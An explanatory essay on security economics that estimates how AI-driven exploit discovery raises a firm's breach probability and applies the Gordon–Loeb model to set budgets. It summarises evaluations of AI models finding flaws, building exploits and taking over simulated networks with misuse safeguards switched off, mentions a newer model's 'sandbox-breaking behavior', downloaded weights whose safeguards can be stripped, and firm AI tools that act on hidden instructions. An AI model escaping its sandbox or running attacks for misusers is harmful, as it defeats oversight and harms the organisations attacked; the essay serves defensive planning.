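# Optimal security investment when AI sharply raises breach probability

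## What a security budget buys, and what AI has made cheap

A security budget is the money an organisation spends to keep attackers out of its computer systems and to limit the damage if they get in. It pays for staff, software, outside testers, backups and insurance. No budget makes an organisation completely safe. Each further dollar usually lowers the chance of a serious breach by a little less than the one before, and economists who study security budgets look for the point at which the next dollar costs more than the loss it prevents.

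The optimal level of security spending depends on how likely a breach is, and AI put the old estimates of that likelihood in doubt during 2026. Some AI models can now find software flaws and build working attacks on them within hours, at a price a small criminal group could afford. Most firms set their budgets to defend against attackers who needed scarce experts for both tasks.

### One attack, from flaw to loss

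A hypothetical firm would lose $20 million in a serious breach. The software on its file-transfer server contains a flaw, meaning a mistake that an attacker could use, and nobody has noticed it for years. (Security professionals call this a "vulnerability", but economists use that word for a probability.)

An attacker who finds a software flaw before the supplier does has a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. If the supplier finds the flaw first, it publishes a patch, which attackers can study to find the flaw. The patch protects a firm only once the firm installs it. Many organisations take weeks or months to do so, and some take years, because installing a patch can mean shutting down a system that people need. Much real-world harm comes from flaws that already have a patch, according to *Assessing Claude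 Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the AI company Anthropic.

Next the attacker needs an exploit, a working method or program that uses the flaw to break in. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that a sophisticated one can take a skilled person days or weeks to build. The exploit gives the attacker access to one machine, which is seldom the one they want. So the attacker moves through the network, collects passwords, copies the customer database and encrypts the servers. The $20 million covers the lost trading days, repairs, ransom demand and lawsuits that follow.

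The firm can spend money at every stage of this.

| Stage of the attack | What the budget buys | What that involves |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone attacks | Finding flaws | Staff, tools or outside testers search the firm's code and settings |
| A flaw becomes known | Fixing flaws | Staff write or install patches and check that nothing else breaks |
| Break-in | Limiting exposure | Fewer systems face the internet, logins need a second proof of identity, and walls divide the network |
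| Movement through the network | Detecting intruders | Software and analysts watch for odd behaviour and cut the attacker off |
| Damage | Recovering | Backups and rehearsed plans shorten the outage |
| Loss | Insurance | An insurer pays part of the bill |

Finding a flaw improves security only once someone fixes it. Spending on recovery reduces the loss from a breach but not the chance of one, and insurance transfers part of that loss to the insurer.

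### The steps AI has made cheap

AI has made it cheaper for attackers to find a flaw, build an exploit and move through a network. Defenders can use the same capabilities to search and test their own systems. AI has helped less with the slow work of installing patches on machines that must keep running.

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, then gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guess and wrote a report, with a demonstration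 attack if it had found something. Separate copies of the model each examined a different file, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy checked whether each report was real and worth attention.

The researchers report thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws, including zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The counts depend partly on the model's own severity ratings, but human contractors who checked 198 reports gave exactly the same rating in 89% of them. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws when Anthropic published its findings.

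The OpenBSD search cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs. Besides a 27-year-old flaw, it turned up several dozen other findings, at some hundreds of dollars each. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the $20,000 total is the figure to budget with. It excludes the human checking that followed.

AI has also made exploits cheap to build. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. The model picked 40 that looked usable and built a working exploit for more than half of them. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000, and a harder one took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

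In several thousand scans of Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not use any of them to break in remotely because Linux has several layers of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect such hard barriers to keep their value. They expect less from defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious, since a model can keep working through tedious steps.

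*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines what the model can do after a break-in. AISI built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulation gave the model a foothold inside the network from the start. It also lacked the defenses that firms get by spending on detection, since no staff watched for intruders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The April result therefore doesn't show how a well-monitored firm would fare.

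Later tests were less reassuring. In May, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests of the two OpenAI models on a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against misuse switched off, the models took over the network in every completed run.

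Criminals have used AI in the same way outside the laboratory. IAPS describes a campaign in early 2026 in which a single attacker reportedly used AI to automate much of the work of attacking nine Mexican government organisations. In under two months, the attacker compromised hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizen records.

A $20,000 search is a small expense for a large software company or a ransomware gang, but a large one for the volunteers who maintain much of the open-source code inside commercial products. IAPS doubts that independent researchers will spend thousands of dollars to report flaws to projects that pay little or nothing for the reports. Anthropic has since set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A firm that mostly buys its software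 gains the least directly, and gets a longer queue of patches to install.

### How large the jump was

Some people were sceptical of Mythos Preview from the start, and they were partly right. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers building exploits and finding flaws separately.

AI has clearly become better at building exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. Some people had seen no gap between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Epoch attributes partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

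*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how AI models performed on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview used 21 of the flaws to gain full control of the engine. No other model did this with any of them under the same set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's academic authors checked the results.

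The gain in finding flaws is harder to establish. The number of serious flaws published at 21 notable organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also given away up to $100 million in use of Mythos Preview, and more spending would produce more findings with any competent model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI scanners had already searched. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves human time.

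The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also found something "fishy" in Anthropic's figures, because so many flaws had been reported and almost none patched, and he objected that the company would not release the details. One reader replied that without those details Schneier could not know the claim was false either, which seems right. Anthropic has a reason for secrecy, since details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking most of the count.

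Newer figures somewhat support Epoch's reading but don't settle the matter. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the company tested this newer model, released in November, on 1,829 publicly known flaws. It rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That lead is modest, and a model may remember public flaws rather than find them.

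A budget-setter can act before the dispute is settled. If Schneier is right, models that anyone could use could already find flaws cheaply before April. The spike in published flaws would then show what can be found when someone spends enough on searching, and attackers can pay for searches too.

### What is on sale now

Anyone can now buy access to a stronger model than the one Anthropic held back in April. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, sold at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. Fable is open to all users, but filters block requests to build exploits or to break into systems as a test, and an older model answers those requests instead. Users need no special permission to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts.

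A firm has to prove who it is to get the fuller version. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work, such as confirming that a flaw is real, and is open to individuals as well as firms. Anthropic aims to answer those applications within two days. The middle tier allows exploit building for authorised tests and is open only to organisations, which must document their testing work. The highest is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Without joining the programme, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5.2 scan their own code through a product called Claude Security.

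These safeguards apply only to people who use Anthropic's service. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with the computers to run it can download it and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. On three new simulated networks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available in six to twelve months, and on this evidence it took about six. An attacker can therefore use a model about half a year behind the best with nothing blocked, while a firm with an ordinary account has the best model with exploit building blocked.

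### The decisions in front of a budget-setter

Suppose the invented firm used to put its breach probability at 10%. That is the chance of a serious breach in a year if the firm adds no security spending to what it has. Suppose the true figure is now 30%. Its expected loss, which is the breach probability multiplied by the $20 million at stake, has gone from $2 million a year to $6 million. Whoever sets the budget then has these questions to answer, roughly in this order:

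1. How far has the breach probability really risen? The move from 10% to 30% is an assumption, and a real firm needs evidence for its own figure. One input is the time to exploit, the time between a flaw becoming public and its first use in an attack.
2. How much should the firm add in total? Spending the whole extra $4 million would usually be too much, because added spending removes only part of the risk.
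3. How will attackers respond? A stronger lock on one door may send them to another door, or to another firm.
4. How should the money divide between finding, fixing, detecting and recovering? More searching buys little if staff cannot keep up with the flaws they already know about.
5. Should the firm spend now or wait? Security tools may be better and cheaper in six months, but the firm carries the higher risk until then.
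6. Whom else would a breach hurt? Customers and suppliers bear losses that never reach the firm's accounts.
7. How much of that harm does liability law send back to the firm?
8. How much of the remaining loss should the firm insure, and what will the insurer demand in return?
9. Have other firms changed their budgets? Their spending is a tempting benchmark, and a poor one if they have been slow to react.
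10. A year later, did the money lower the breach probability, or did it only produce documents that satisfy an auditor?

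## Estimating how far a firm's breach probability has risen

To set its security budget, a firm needs to know its probability of a breach, but news about AI-found flaws gives counts and prices, such as thousands of flaws or a few thousand dollars per exploit. The firm can estimate the probability from the number of openings an attacker could reach in a year and the chance that a given opening leads to a breach the firm fails to contain. An opening is any usable way in, such as an unpatched flaw on an internet-facing server, a stolen password, or an employee who runs a malicious file.

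### From openings to a probability

The formula is:

v = 1 − exp(−openings × chance)

Multiplying the number of openings per year by the chance that each leads to a serious breach gives the average number of serious breaches per year. If openings occur independently, the probability of a year with no serious breach is exp(−average), so the breach probability is v = 1 − exp(−average). When the average is small, v is almost equal to it. As the average grows, v falls further below it, because the average counts a year with two breaches twice.

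For the example firm, 2.1 openings at a 5% chance each give an average of 0.105 breaches a year, so v is about 10%. With 4.2 openings at 8.5% each, the average is 0.357 and v is about 30%. The table breaks both cases into parts that a firm could look for in its own records.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Openings through software flaws | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Openings through stolen passwords and deceived staff | 1.4 | 1.9 |
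| Openings through the firm's own AI tools | 0 | 0.4 |
| **All openings in a year** | **2.1** | **4.2** |
| Chance that an attacker uses an opening | 25% | 34% |
| Chance that the firm then fails to contain the intruder | 20% | 25% |
| **Chance that an opening becomes an uncontained breach** | **5%** | **8.5%** |
| **Breach probability (v)** | **10%** | **30%** |

All of these numbers are invented. The evidence supports the direction of most of them, and the size of only a few.

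Openings aren't independent, since a bad year for one kind of attack is often a bad year for others. For the same average number of breaches, this clustering slightly lowers the chance of at least one. If the firm were equally likely to face a mild year (an average of 0.10 breaches) and a harsh one (0.61), v would be 28% instead of 30%. This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

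### How fast a public flaw becomes an opening

Attackers can't exploit a flaw that the firm has already patched, so the first row of the table depends on whether the firm patches each flaw before attackers can exploit it. Firms used to patch in time fairly often. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 arrived 59 days after Microsoft published the patch.

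Suppose the example firm installs patches in about a month, and that each year attackers somewhere start using 1.9 of the flaws on its exposed systems. On the 2020 timings, the firm would have patched 16 of every 25 such flaws before attackers started using them. The other 9 would have left it with 0.7 openings a year. If exploits now arrive within a day or two, all 1.9 become openings, even though attackers use no more flaws than before.

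Many firms patch more slowly than that. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* tracks how organisations fix flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws that affected them, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix, which probably explains much of the delay.

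Meanwhile attackers sped up. According to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a digest of Mandiant's latest annual report, the average time to exploit in 2025 was minus 7 days. The figure is negative because attackers so often used a flaw before it was public or had a patch. It covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited, so it doesn't describe a typical flaw. Still, a firm working from 2020 timings was already underestimating its risk before Mythos Preview existed.

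In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested how much further AI could shorten the time it takes to turn a patch into an exploit. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs web-page code, along with the software before and after each fix, but not the original bug reports. The model had to work back from each patch to the flaw. It found a way to trigger 14 of the flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes, and turned 8 into working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had put the fix for that first flaw in its public code 18 days before the corrected browser reached users, so even a firm that installs every update on the day it comes out would have been exposed.

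The Windows test was harder, because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview worked on 21 patches for the core of the operating system and produced 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The exploits cost $15,700 in all, about $2,000 each, and the slowest took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Microsoft's automatic patching service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a firm's machines, and forces a restart on day 11.

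Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". A firm that uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait should expect them to understate the risk, since Microsoft calibrated them to human attackers.

The results overstate the change in some ways. The Firefox exploits ran against one component and would not have taken over a complete browser. All the Windows flaws required the attacker to already be on the machine, so they affect whether the firm can contain an intruder but add no openings. Xiao and colleagues also left out the work of choosing targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The model failed on more than half the patches in each set. If attackers could speed up only the 41% of cases in which the model succeeded, the example firm would have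 about 1.2 openings through flaws instead of 1.9, and v would be 26%.

The assumed 1.9 is therefore somewhat high for June, but it looks more reasonable for December, when attackers can download a model that matched a newer Anthropic model on simulated networks.

### How many breaches begin with a flaw

Faster exploits matter only for breaches that start with a flaw. Verizon puts these at 31% of breaches, making flaws the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years, while stolen or guessed passwords fell to 13%. Mandiant's figure for 2025 is 32% of the investigations in which it could identify how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). IBM's security researchers found 40% in a different set of cases, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). The example firm's old figure, 0.7 openings out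 of 2.1, or about 33%, is close to the two lower estimates. This comparison makes the simplifying assumption that each kind of opening is equally dangerous.

The 31% is best treated as a baseline from before AI's effect, because Verizon's data stops in late 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this predates the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding and attributes the figure to slow patching. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Mandiant, likewise does not treat 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

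The share varies by industry: 38% in manufacturing, 34% in education, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare, according to Verizon. Among attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees it is about a quarter, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. These differences change v by only a few percentage points. If everything else grew as in the table, v would be about 28% if the example firm were a hospital with a 20% share, and 31% if it were a manufacturer.

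Faster exploits alone also can't produce the example's rise. If 31% of breaches start with flaws, and that route becomes three times as dangerous while the others stay the same, v rises from 10% to about 16%. For v to reach 30%, attacks through flaws would have to become nearly nine times as dangerous. Anyone who argues that breach probability has tripled has to believe that AI also helps attackers deceive staff or spread once inside.

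There is some evidence for both. Verizon found that in simulated attacks on employees, the median success rate was 40% higher through voice calls and text messages than through email. Mandiant now ranks voice phishing as the second most common way for attackers to get in, at 11%. Attackers are using AI, but mostly for known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon examined involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. The table therefore raises openings through passwords and deceived staff by only about a third, and that increase is closer to a guess than the one for flaws.

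A firm can check the table against the next editions of the Verizon and Mandiant reports. If the "after" column is right, about 45% of breaches should now begin with a flaw. If the share in those reports is still about a third, the table's estimate for flaws was too high or its estimates for the other routes were too low.

### More flaws found, a smaller share used

The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI has caused a surge in attacks that exploit flaws. Howden Re's *Cyber's next phase starts here* (2026), an outlook from a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, describes an "exploitation gap". AI appears to be driving up the number of flaws discovered, but the share that attackers exploit has been lower in 2026 than in the previous three years. Over the same period, the time to exploit has shrunk, and zero-days have made up a growing part of the flaws that attackers use. Harriet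 Gruen, who heads the broker's cyber threat intelligence, calls the gap "an open question" and doesn't think anyone should get comfortable.

Part of the gap arises because a firm's risk comes from the number of flaws attackers exploit, which can rise even as the share of known flaws they exploit falls. Suppose attackers exploit 200 of 40,000 known flaws in one year and 240 of 80,000 in the next. The share falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, but the number rises by a fifth.

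Timing must account for some of the rest. Attackers have had three years to exploit a flaw published in 2023, and others have had that long to notice, compared with a few months for a flaw published in August 2026. Recent flaws therefore look safer than old ones on this measure, and AI has made recent flaws an unusually large part of the total.

Other explanations should reassure a firm. Defenders did much of the new searching, through programmes such as Project Glasswing, so many of the new flaws may have become public only along with a patch. Others may be in software that no criminal cares about. Attackers may also have little use for new flaws while three-quarters of the old listed ones remain unfixed, and a ransomware gang may be limited mainly by how many victims it can extort at once.

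If defenders' searching is the main cause, the gap should persist, because the extra flaws would never have led to attacks. If delay is the main cause, exploitation of 2026's flaws should rise during 2027. I doubt that either explanation accounts for the whole gap, and neither justifies raising a firm's risk in proportion to the number of discoveries, so the example holds the number of flaws that attackers use at 1.9 a year. If that number doubled as well, v would be about 40%.

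### Openings that the firm's own AI creates

Besides facing attackers who use AI, a firm adds openings for attack when it gives its own AI tools access to its code, credentials and computers. The clearest case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked on a malicious search ad and installed a tampered copy of a common developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the interviews included a video call with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. *Fake Interview of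 Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the engineer then downloaded a coding assignment onto a work computer, and malicious code inside it ran without triggering the security software.

On 20 October the attackers used that computer to get into an internal Binance AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the machines of two wallet engineers. One of those machines held a token for deploying software. Nine days later the attackers used the token to run a script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they drained 233 million units of the currency XRP from five internet-connected wallets, then took other currencies. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies.

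In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element. The poisoned download, fake recruiter, reused credentials and overly broad deployment permission are all old techniques, and "none of it required a model". That seems right. The attackers were already inside Binance when they reached the AI tool, which turned one compromised laptop into three, so in this case it belongs in the estimate as an increase in the chance of an uncontained breach. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool could reach more than the engineer's job required.

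In other firms, attackers could get in through an AI tool, for instance one that reads email or web pages from strangers and can act on instructions hidden in them. The example allows 0.4 openings a year for this. Nobody has the data to say whether that is a good figure, but a firm can at least list the AI tools that hold credentials or can run commands on other people's machines. Unapproved tools are harder to list. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users do so through accounts the company does not control. Source code is the most common type of data they submit to outside AI services.

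Binance also shows that a low failure rate gives little protection to a firm that attracts many attempts. It said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 before this one. That is roughly one failure in 58, although the earlier threats may not have been comparable.

### Which assumption matters most

The formula depends on the openings and the chance only through their product, so a 10% error in either has the same effect on v. In the example, the openings doubled while the chance rose by a factor of 1.7, so the openings contributed slightly more to the rise in v. It would be 19% if only the openings had changed and 16% if only the chance had.

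| Change to the "after" case | Breach probability |
|---|---|
| Chance per opening stays at 5% | 19% |
| Exploits come no faster than in 2020 | 23% |
| Exploits come faster only at the June test's success rate | 26% |
| None (the example as given) | 30% |
| Attackers use twice as many flaws | 40% |
| Chance per opening is 12% | 40% |

A real firm is most likely to be wrong about the chance that an opening leads to a serious breach. It can count openings, at least roughly, from scans of its exposed systems, its patch dates and its phishing tests, but it has had too few serious breaches to estimate that chance reliably. At the example's old rates, the firm would suffer one about every nine and a half years.

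The outside evidence on containment is thin, and most of it comes from security companies. CrowdStrike reported that attackers in 2025 needed an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, repeats this figure. The median intruder in Mandiant's cases stayed undetected for 14 days, up from 11. These figures support a rise from 20%, and the 25% in the table is a modest choice. A firm can get a better estimate by hiring testers to break in several times from an ordinary employee's laptop and recording how often its staff stop them.

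The expected loss is $3.8 million at a breach probability of 19% and $8 million at 40%. A budget-setter should use that whole range in later calculations, with 30% as the central case.

### Figures that mislead

The most common error is to treat the number of published flaws as a measure of breach risk. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws in May was more than three times the 2025 baseline, but a firm's own risk need not have risen as much, because most of those flaws will never matter to it. A flaw becomes an opening only if the firm runs the software, an attacker can reach it, and somebody builds an exploit that arrives before the patch. More published flaws do lengthen the patching queue, which can delay the fixes that matter. Any such delay will show up in the firm's own patch dates.

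Security companies' counts of attacks deserve similar caution. Currat and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025, and Beazley Security's finding that active exploitation rose by 43% in the first quarter of 2026. Each count covers only what one company can see, and it grows when the company gains customers, improves its detection or widens its definition. The company also sells protection against the attacks it counts. An attack that would have happened anyway counts as "AI-enabled" if the attacker used a chatbot to write the email. Currat and colleagues also report estimates of the worldwide annual cost of cyber incidents, which range from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion.

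Even a careful source's press release can misstate its findings. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for its breach report, states that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. In the report itself, the 45% covers everyone who regularly uses AI on a work device, with or without approval.

The opposite error is to conclude from a quiet quarter that the firm is safe. A firm with a v of 10% has a 97% chance of getting through a quarter without a serious breach, and a firm with a v of 30% still has a 91% chance. If the board starts out thinking the two figures equally likely, it should put the chance that the higher one is right at 48% after one quiet quarter and 44% after a quiet year. It would take about five and a half years without a serious breach to bring that down to 20%. Late patches, phishing tests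 that fool staff and intrusions caught in time happen far more often than serious breaches, so a firm that counts them every quarter will learn much sooner which figure is closer.

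## Setting the total with the Gordon–Loeb model

The example firm now puts its breach probability at 30%, within a range of 19% to 40%, and a serious breach would cost it $20 million. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) introduced the usual way to turn such figures into a budget, now called the Gordon–Loeb model. The model gives the amount a firm should add to its existing security. In the simplest version, the example firm should add about $675,000 a year. That is about a ninth of its expected loss of $6 million, and far less than the $4 million increase in that loss.

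### What the firm is minimising

Added spending, z, costs the firm money, and so does the risk that remains. Gordon and Loeb write S(z, v) for the breach probability left after a firm with a starting probability of v has added z. The firm should choose the z that makes its total cost as small as possible:

total cost = S(z, v) × L + z

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S. A firm with no risk stays that way whatever it spends. A firm that spends nothing extra on security keeps its starting breach probability. Each added dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before it, and enough money brings it close to zero but never all the way.

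The firm should therefore keep adding money until the next dollar cuts its expected loss by exactly one dollar. If S′ is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending, that point is where

−S′ × L = 1

Economists call this the first-order condition.

Gordon and Loeb treat a 30% chance of losing $20 million as no worse than a certain loss of $6 million. That is reasonable for a firm that could absorb the $20 million. A firm that the breach would bankrupt should spend more than the model gives, and Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for that reason. They also hold the attackers' behaviour fixed and leave out harm to customers and suppliers.

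### The example firm's budget

To get a figure, the firm needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb offer two, and they chose this one partly because it is simple:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

Here α is the productivity of spending, and β sets how steeply the risk falls. We can call this the proportional formula, because the remaining risk is always proportional to v. With β = 1, spending 1/α halves the breach probability. The example firm has α = 0.00001 per dollar, so $100,000 halves its risk. The next halving takes another $200,000, and the one after that another $400,000.

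With β = 1, the first-order condition becomes αvL / (αz + 1)² = 1, and solving for z gives

z = (√(αvL) − 1) / α

| | v = 10% | v = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no added spending | $2,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| **Best added spending** | **$347,000** | **$675,000** |
| Breach probability that remains | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Expected loss that remains | $447,000 | $775,000 |
| Total cost | $794,000 | $1,449,000 |

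The $675,000 includes the $347,000, so a firm that had the right budget before needs to find another $327,000.

Optimal spending less than doubles when the risk triples, because the return on security spending falls quickly. At a breach probability of 30%, the first dollar saves $60 of expected loss. The next dollar saves $15 after $100,000 of spending, $3 after $347,000, and $1 after $675,000. Spending reduces both the remaining risk and the share of it that another dollar removes, so the return is inversely proportional to the square of (αz + 1). The optimal value of (αz + 1) therefore grows with the square root of the risk. When the risk triples, it rises by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which takes spending plus $100,000 from $447,000 to $775,000.

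The breach probability that remains also rises by a factor of √3, so a firm that responds to AI exactly as the model prescribes will still be less safe than it was, with a serious breach in about one year in 26 instead of one in 45. Getting back to 2.2% would take $1.24 million a year, which the firm's own losses can't justify because the last dollar would reduce expected losses by only 33 cents.

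If the firm keeps spending $347,000 while v rises to 30%, its remaining breach probability is 6.7% and its total cost is about $240,000 a year above the minimum.

The firm can act on a rough estimate of v. The optimal budget is $516,000 if v is 19% and $794,000 if v is 40%. Because total cost changes little near its minimum, a firm that spends $675,000 loses only $32,000 a year in the first case and $19,000 in the second, compared with knowing v exactly. Debating for another six months whether v is 25% or 35% would cost more than using the wrong value.

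### How well the money works

α is much harder to estimate than v. Instead of asking for α directly, it is more concrete to ask how much the firm would have to spend to halve its breach probability.

| Cost of halving the breach probability | α per dollar | Best spending, v = 10% | Best spending, v = 30% | Breach probability that remains, v = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.00002 | $266,000 | $498,000 | 2.7% |
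| $100,000 | 0.00001 | $347,000 | $675,000 | 3.9% |
| $200,000 | 0.000005 | $432,000 | $895,000 | 5.5% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.000001 | $414,000 | $1,449,000 | 12.2% |

Halving α raises the budget and doubling it lowers the budget, because a firm with productive tools gets most of the benefit early and can stop sooner. The pattern reverses if security is very unproductive. At a breach probability of 30%, the best budget peaks at $1.5 million, when halving the risk also costs $1.5 million. The budget falls as halving the risk becomes more expensive, and it reaches zero when that would cost $6 million or more.

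The example firm's α is optimistic. Few firms of that size could be sure of halving their risk for $100,000, and the bottom row of the table may be more realistic for many. In that row, spending rises by a factor of 3.5 when the risk triples, so the square root is a poor guide to the change in the budget when α is small.

Some of the risk may also remain no matter how much the firm spends. If 5 of the 30 percentage points are irreducible in this way, the firm should spend $607,000 and accept a remaining breach probability of 8.5%.

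AI could move α in either direction. Gordon (2025), in *Risk Matters*, describes it as strengthening both defences and attacks. If attackers triple v for the example firm and AI scanning tools double α, the budget should rise from $347,000 to $498,000. If v triples and faster attackers make old defences half as productive, it should rise to $895,000. With v tripled, a finance director who argues that AI tools let the firm hold its budget flat is assuming, roughly, that they make security spending 4.4 times as productive.

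Gordon and Loeb wrote a 2026 paper on budgeting in the age of AI with Lei Zhou, a colleague at Maryland. According to Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), they keep the model unchanged and advise firms to update its inputs (the probability of an attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of spending) as threats change. They also list eight obstacles, among them that nobody sees the savings from a prevented attack, and that the finance chief often controls the budget while the security chief answers for the results.

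That division matters especially for α, because the security chief usually supplies the estimate. Over most of the plausible range, a lower α justifies a larger budget, so a security chief who wants more money gains by understating what each dollar achieves. The finance chief can reduce this problem by asking for a separate estimate for each project.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, shows how to do this without a formula for S. The firm lists its data stores, estimates v and L for each, and spends another $1 million on a store as long as that would cut the expected loss by at least $1 million.

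The guide gives the example of a manufacturer with 20 such data stores. One has a 60% probability of a breach, which would cost $100 million. The first $1 million spent on protecting it cuts the expected loss from $60 million to $15 million, and the next three cut it to $6.7 million, $3.8 million and $2.4 million. A fifth million would save only about $0.7 million, so the firm spends $4 million. It spends only $3 million on a store of the same value with an 80% breach probability. The guide assumes that spending reduces breach probability faster for the most exposed data, so further spending there stops being worthwhile sooner.

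### When the breach probability is close to certain

Gordon and Loeb's other formula puts spending in the exponent:

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

Here each dollar removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, but that share depends on where the firm started. With the example firm's α, $10,000 removes 21% of the remaining risk if v is 10%, 11% if v is 30%, and only 0.1% if v is 99%. The first-order condition gives

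z = ln(−αvL × ln v) / (−α × ln v)

| Starting breach probability | Best added spending with the exponent formula |
|---|---|
| 10% | $166,000 |
| 30% | $355,000 |
| 50% | $612,000 |
| 90% | $2,793,000 |
| 98.6% | $7,253,000 |
| 99% | $6,847,000 |
| 99.5% | $0 |

As the breach probability increases, optimal spending rises to a peak of about $7.3 million and then falls to zero. When a breach is almost certain, the first dollar spent reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar, so the firm should not spend it.

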